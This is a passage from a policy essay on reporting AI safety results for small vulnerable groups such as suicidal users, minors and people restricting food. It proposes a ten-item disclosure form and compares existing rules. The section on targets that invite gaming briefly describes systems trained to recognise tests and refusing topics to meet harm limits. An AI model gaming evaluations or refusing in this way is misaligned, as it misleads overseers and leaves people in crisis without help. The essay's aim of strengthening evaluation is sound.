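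Some minors get past the rule that users must be adults. In its December post, Anthropic said that users confirm their age when they open an account, that classifiers flag those who later say they are under 18, and that it was developing another classifier for subtler signs of age. A measured harm rate for minors would have to include those who hide their age, who are the hardest to find.

The September card also pools the single-message results for suicide and self-harm across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so it doesn't show the failure rate in each language. Fable 5.1's score without a system prompt implies roughly 16 failures in 2,300 cases. If the cases were split equally, each language had about 330. If all 16 failures were in Hindi, the failure rate for Hindi would be about 5%, and the pooled score would still be 99.30%. There is no reason to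 think the failures were so concentrated, but the pooled score can't rule it out.

For longer conversations about disordered eating, Anthropic reports its experts' observations but no failure rate. Some of these observations are more useful than a score would be. For instance, the experts found that when users described restrictive eating, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate calorie figures for them, usually to persuade them to eat more. A diet app developer can act on that finding but can't tell from it how often the problem occurs.

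Anthropic's card doesn't report how common each group of vulnerable users is, so nobody can convert its failure rates on constructed tests into a harm rate for real users. OpenAI published the prevalence of each group but no failure rate in traffic. Its prevalence figures can't be combined with Anthropic's failure rates, because the two companies' figures describe different products and their definitions of failure differ.

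### An outside test of many developers' models

Developers choose their own scenarios and graders, so their results are hard to compare. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model versions from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

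The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newer models were less reliable when the danger was hidden in an ordinary task, such as writing a farewell note to loved ones or a story that resembled the user's own situation. A test that included only users who openly ask for help would miss these failures.

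A claim of "almost no cases" also needs a sample size. Fifty thousand conversations divided among 77 versions is about 650 each, or four per simulated user. For a version with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.46% if all 650 conversations were independent, and 1.9% if conversations with the same simulated user always ended alike. Under the second assumption, if a third of the simulated users had mania, the upper bound for that group would be 5.6%. These bounds are calculated from Transluce's totals and apply only to users like the simulated ones, many of whom Transluce designed as difficult edge cases.

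Transluce also compared the developer interface with the chat apps that most people use, and found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners showing where to get help. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, in which the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%. Both could be right, since Transluce looked at several developers and at different behaviours. Another possible explanation is that the system prompt fits Anthropic's own test unusually well. Before the release, Anthropic added instructions to the prompt to correct weaknesses its reviewers had found in testing. If it then scored the model on the same scenarios, the 94% would partly measure how well it had fixed those weaknesses, and the score could be lower on new scenarios.

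Outsiders can examine Transluce's results more closely than either developer's, because Transluce released the transcripts, the judges' verdicts and the descriptions of the simulated users. It depended on the developers for some of its access and for anonymised information about real conversations, and it published a template of the agreements it signed with them. It also released a dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Researchers could use this dataset to weight the simulated results by how common each kind of conversation is, if the simulated users resemble real ones.

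## What a report on small groups should contain

Anthropic's table of suicide scores left out the number of conversations the scores were based on, so readers had to work it out from the margins of error. A report on a small group needs ten pieces of information like this. None of the standards compared below covers all ten, so the following list is a proposal.

### Ten items and the mistakes they prevent

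1. The claim and its limit, with the date on which the developer fixed them. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can always pick one that the system meets. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For full marks, a report must state whether the developer set its thresholds before or after the test. The developer should also compare the limit with the upper bound, not the observed rate. One STREAM example treats any score under 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. On a 48-question test, the size of another STREAM example, a model with a true score of 65% would land below 60% about one time in five.

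2. The group's definition and prevalence. Without a definition, the developer can shrink the group to its easiest members, and without the prevalence, nobody can convert a failure rate into a number of people. Publishing both inputs also exposes errors. Yu and colleagues multiply failure rates by prevalence for four kinds of harmful request, and two of their four products are wrong. By their own formula, the system would comply with a request for violent or extremist content in about 0.15% of queries, not 1.15%, and with one for sexual content in 0.9%, not 0.12%. The correction reverses the order of the two.

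3. How the developer obtained the cases, and what share of the group its classifier misses. Otherwise readers may apply a result from polite simulated users to real ones. The report should also say whether the developer used the same cases to improve the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the EU, warns that systems trained on a test's contents may score higher than they would on unseen data.

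4. Failures and cases as whole numbers. A score of 98% could mean one failure in 50 cases or 100 in 5,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is 9.1% in the first case and 2.4% in the second.

5. The number of distinct scenarios or users. This stops a developer from presenting five scenarios run ten times each as 50 independent cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in its publication AI 800-3. As NIST's *New Report* explains, accuracy on the questions in a test differs from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and the second is more uncertain. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

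6. The interval method and confidence level. A reader who knows that the developer used the simple normal formula will not trust a margin of zero on a perfect score. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, make confidence intervals optional.

7. The smallest harm rate or difference that the test would probably have detected. This keeps readers from taking "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

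8. The grader's error rates for this group, and how often experts agreed with each other. A grader that misses half the failures makes a system look twice as safe. The International Network's guide calls for checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For a small group, that sample has to come from the group itself.

9. Every group that the developer examined, including those with too few cases to judge, and every earlier attempt at the same test. A system with a harm rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 independent tests.

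10. Any pooling or correction, with the direct estimate next to the adjusted one. Readers could otherwise mistake data about other users for evidence about this group.

### The form filled in for an invented group

Suppose a company runs a homework assistant for teenagers and wants to claim that it responds safely to those who restrict their food. The data support the claim if the upper bound, after any corrections, is below the limit. They refute it if the lower bound (the lowest harm rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence) is above the limit. Otherwise, there is not enough data. All the figures in the form are invented or calculated from invented ones.

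| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and limit | Version 3 responds harmfully in fewer than 1% of the group's conversations that the classifier can find (95% confidence). Date fixed: 1 March |
| Group and prevalence | Conversations in which a user aged 13 to 17 describes restricting food: about 2,000 of 4 million in March (0.05%) |
| Source of cases | Random sample of flagged conversations, one per user. A clinician confirmed that each belonged to the group. The classifier finds about 90% of the group's conversations |
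| Failures and cases | 2 in 628 |
| Distinct users | 628 |
| Interval | Exact binomial. Upper bound just under 1.0% before any correction |
| Power | 97% if the true rate is 0.1%, 39% if it is 0.5%, assuming a perfect grader |
| Grader error | The model grader caught 80 of 100 failures that clinicians had found in other conversations with the group. Clinicians confirmed both failures in the sample |
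| Groups examined | Six. The company named this one in advance as its main claim. Four others have results in an annex, and one had nine cases, too few to judge. First attempt |
| Pooling and correction | No pooling. Upper bound after correction for missed failures: 1.25% |
| Verdict | Not enough data |

With a perfect grader, up to two failures in 628 cases would support the claim, 12 or more would refute it, and anything in between would leave it open. The company found two failures, so without the row on grader error it would have announced success. But the grader catches an estimated 80% of failures, which raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.25%. If it catches only 72%, the lowest value compatible with the clinicians' check, the bound is 1.4%.

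To fix this, the company needs a fresh sample of about 785 conversations, again allowing two failures, or about 870 to allow for the grader's lower figure. It can't just add conversations to the existing sample until the bound drops below 1%, because it has already seen the result. It should have checked the grader before choosing the sample size.

The first row also limits the claim to conversations the classifier finds. If the system failed in all of the 10% that the classifier misses, the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole group would be about 11%.

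### What existing rules require

| Rule or standard | Status | What it asks for on subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for drug applications | Law | Safety data by sex, age and race |
| CONSORT, for reports of clinical trials | Voluntary, but many journals require it | Which subgroup analyses the researchers planned beforehand |
| New York City's hiring-tool audits | Law | Selection rates by sex and race, with an exception for small categories |
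| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but helps developers show that they comply with the Act | Valid and reproducible evaluations |
| NIST documentation templates (draft) | Voluntary | Results by group, as an option |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Yu and colleagues' checklist | Voluntary | Nothing |

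None of these sets a minimum number of cases for a subgroup or requires an upper bound on its harm rate. Medicine comes closest to requiring companies to look for harm in subgroups. US regulations require companies seeking approval for a drug to break down its safety data by sex, age and race, and where appropriate by other traits, such as kidney failure. But reporting a group's results doesn't make them informative. International guidelines for drugs for long-term use suggest testing about 1,500 patients in total before approval. A group that makes up 2% of them has 30 members, and if none of the 30 has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be 9.5%.

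CONSORT deals with a different problem, which is searching many subgroups and reporting the striking one. It asks researchers to separate the analyses they planned from those they added later. This matches the first item on the list above and part of the ninth.

New York City's rules are the most explicit about small groups. Employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias. The auditor compares each category's selection rate with that of the category with the highest rate. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets the auditor leave out of this comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) point out in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that this exclusion matches long-standing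 federal guidelines on employee selection.

According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the audit's published summary must justify excluding a category and give the number of applicants in it and their selection or scoring rate, so that readers can make the comparison the audit left out. An AI developer that leaves out a small group should have to do at least as much.

A cut-off based on share is still the wrong one. The auditor may leave out a category with 1.9% of 100,000 applicants, even though its 1,900 members are enough for a useful comparison, but must include a category with 3% of 200 applicants, which has six members. Applied to chat assistants, the 2% rule would exempt nearly every group discussed so far, including ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. In a service with 100 million weekly users, a group of almost two million could go unexamined. A minimum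 number of cases would make more sense, and the report should list groups below it as too small to judge.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to describe how the system performs for specific groups, "when appropriate", in their instructions to the organisations that deploy it. A general chat assistant does not normally count as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the code of practice. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. A regulator could argue that a safety score for all users lacks external validity for teenagers in crisis, but that would be an interpretation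 of the code.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each test item as well as the aggregate. If each item also carried a label for the kind of user it represents, outsiders could calculate the subgroup results themselves. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

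The later NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz recommends that developers disclose limitations that their evaluations have revealed and that users might not notice. This creates an awkward incentive, because a developer that never tests a small group has no problems to report for it. The draft also covers only the model itself, not the filters and other safeguards around it, so a failure rate reported under it could differ from the rate in an app that uses the model.

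The scope of the other documents leaves out small groups. The International Network's guide excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a harm rate measures that likelihood. STREAM is about people who might misuse a model, so its 28 criteria don't require results by type of user. A developer could still reuse most of the criteria, which cover the number of test items, uncertainty, grader agreement and thresholds.

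Yu and colleagues' 37-item checklist covers confidence intervals, prevalence and agreement between raters, and it recommends involving affected communities, but it has no item on reporting results by user group. They found that AIR 2024, a well-regarded benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. Its makers had reported an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval.

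### Cost

Filling in the form takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their standard and found that many took only a few sentences. The calculations are also easy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free tool that computes confidence intervals from a spreadsheet of results with four lines of code, including intervals that are jointly valid across several comparisons. Yu and colleagues rate confidence intervals as low effort but estimating real-world prevalence as high effort.

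Reviewing the cases is expensive. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to read and judge each conversation, the 628 in the invented example take about 210 hours. A large company can afford that for several groups, but a small one may not be able to afford it for even one.

A company can be required to report on a group without being required to run tests, because "not enough data" is an acceptable entry. A company that enters this can't then say that its product is safe for the group. Small companies could also share the work of testing. New York's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same hiring tool, although an employer may rely on the result only if it contributed data. Two schools that use the same assistant with the same settings could combine their data in the same way.

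If developers could choose which groups appear on the form, a duty to report might discourage them from testing small groups. A regulator can prevent this by fixing a short list of groups that every form must include. A developer then has to write "no cases" publicly for any listed group it hasn't tested, which is more embarrassing than a modest result.

### People in small cells

A count from a very small group can identify someone. If a school reports that two pupils mentioned self-harm to its assistant and that the assistant failed one of them, classmates may guess who they are.

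Readers can sometimes work out a count that the report leaves out. If the school reports eight failures in total and seven in the other groups, they can subtract. A precise upper bound can also reveal the number of cases, since a bound of 26% with no failures can only mean ten cases. For groups below a minimum size, the school should therefore report publicly only that the group was too small to judge, and withhold enough other figures to prevent subtraction.

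A developer that withholds details from the public report can still show everything to an independent body. McCaslin and colleagues propose this for details that could help someone build a weapon. The developer gives those details to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and the public report includes a statement from that party. For subgroups, the statement could confirm that the developer examined the group and acted on what it found.

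Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold a small group's results when the service is large. Nobody can identify a user from "2 failures in 628" when the group has thousands of members. Constructed tests don't involve real users unless the scenarios copy their conversations.

### Targets that invite gaming

Once a limit decides whether a company can sell its product, the company has a reason to meet that limit in the easiest way. It could define the group to include only the clearest cases, write scenarios that its system handles well, or train the system to recognise the test. A system can also meet a limit on harmful advice by refusing to discuss the subject, which may leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to.

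Some items on the form make these tricks harder. Fixing a definition beforehand prevents anyone from narrowing it after the results arrive, and listing all attempts reveals repeated tries. The International Network's guide recommends keeping test questions or answers private to reduce the risk that a system has already seen them. The remedy for refusals is to count unhelpful ones as failures or report them under a separate limit.

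McCaslin and colleagues also tried to stop developers from complying only superficially. They replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. They then had five people score two reports using a near-final version of the questions, and clarified the wording in response. A form for small groups would need the same trial, because developers could easily answer "describe how you found the cases" without telling the reader anything.

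A company can choose scenarios that favour its system even if the reporting form is well designed. An outside tester who writes new scenarios can prevent this, and for severe harms the extra cost seems justified.

### False reassurance from a formal bound

A bound of 0.8% at 95% confidence covers only one version of a system, one period and one way of finding cases, but it sounds like a scientific guarantee. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security. A company will probably quote the result in its press release and leave out the conditions.

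They suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use, and adding a safety margin as engineers do for bridges. Suppose a developer assumes that real conversations are up to three times as risky as its simulated ones. To claim a failure rate below 1% in real use, it would have to show a rate below 0.33% in the simulation, which takes about 900 cases without a failure instead of 299. The factor of three would be a guess, but stating it would let critics dispute it.

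This objection is strong for constructed tests, where nobody knows how closely the scenarios match real use. But it is a poor reason to publish no bound, because readers would then rely on the overall safety score, which is more reassuring but less informative about the group. A sensible rule would allow the word "supported" only beside the full claim. In the invented example, a company that passed its second test could say that version 3 met the limit for conversations its classifier can find, but not that version 3 is safe for teenagers with eating disorders.

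### Who should set the limit

Developers know their systems best and can set a limit faster than a regulator, but they also profit from a lenient one. Clinicians know which responses are dangerous, though they often disagree about particular cases. People in the group bear the consequences of the failures. In research that Yu and colleagues cite, raters from different demographic groups judged the same responses differently. Men, for example, found them less toxic than women did. A single panel of experts can therefore set a limit that reflects its own values without noticing.

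For mild failures, such as a clumsy or cold reply, it seems reasonable to let developers choose the limit as long as they publish it with their reasons. For failures that could kill someone, a public authority should choose the limit after hearing from clinicians and people who have been in the group. Until one does, a developer can at least have an outside panel set the limit before testing starts.

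The limit should depend on severity. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets for each category of consequence before they enter service. Of the 210 AI benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 separated levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

A report can include severity by weighting failures and adding them up. For a trial benchmark on the mental health of US teenagers, Yu and colleagues gave scenarios weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1, based on how urgently a clinician would need to act. The total helps in deciding what to fix first, but a limit on it would allow severe failures to increase if enough milder ones were prevented. For example, an update that caused ten more failures at weight 1 and 100 fewer at weight 0.1 would leave the total unchanged. Setting a separate limit for each severity level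 avoids this.

It is harder to decide whether the limit should also depend on the number of people affected. In the same trial benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell short in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. These estimates are rough and rely on assumed usage, but they show how much the size of a service matters. If the limit is based on total harm, ChatGPT should face a much stricter one.

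But a limit based only on totals would leave small groups poorly protected. If the limit allowed a service to fail up to 20 people a week in each group, the permitted weekly harm rate would be 0.03% for a group of 70,000 and 2.9% for a group of 700. Members of the smaller group could face 100 times the risk only because their group is small. The earlier objection to weighting a disparity by group size applies here too.

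Both concerns can be met by setting two limits and applying whichever is stricter. A maximum failure rate protects each person, and a maximum number of failures protects the public. Suppose the limits for a severe failure are a rate of 0.1% and a total of 20 people a week. For the group of 70,000, the limit on the total is stricter, and showing that the system meets it takes about 10,500 users without a failure. For the group of 700, the limit on the rate is stricter, and showing that the system meets it takes 2,995 users without a failure, more than four times as many people as the group has in a week.

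If the company can't collect enough cases from the smaller group, even over a longer period, it should keep the strict limit, write "not enough data" on the form, and add safeguards that don't depend on a measured harm rate, such as passing severe cases to a trained person. A looser limit would give people in the group less protection because there is less evidence about them.
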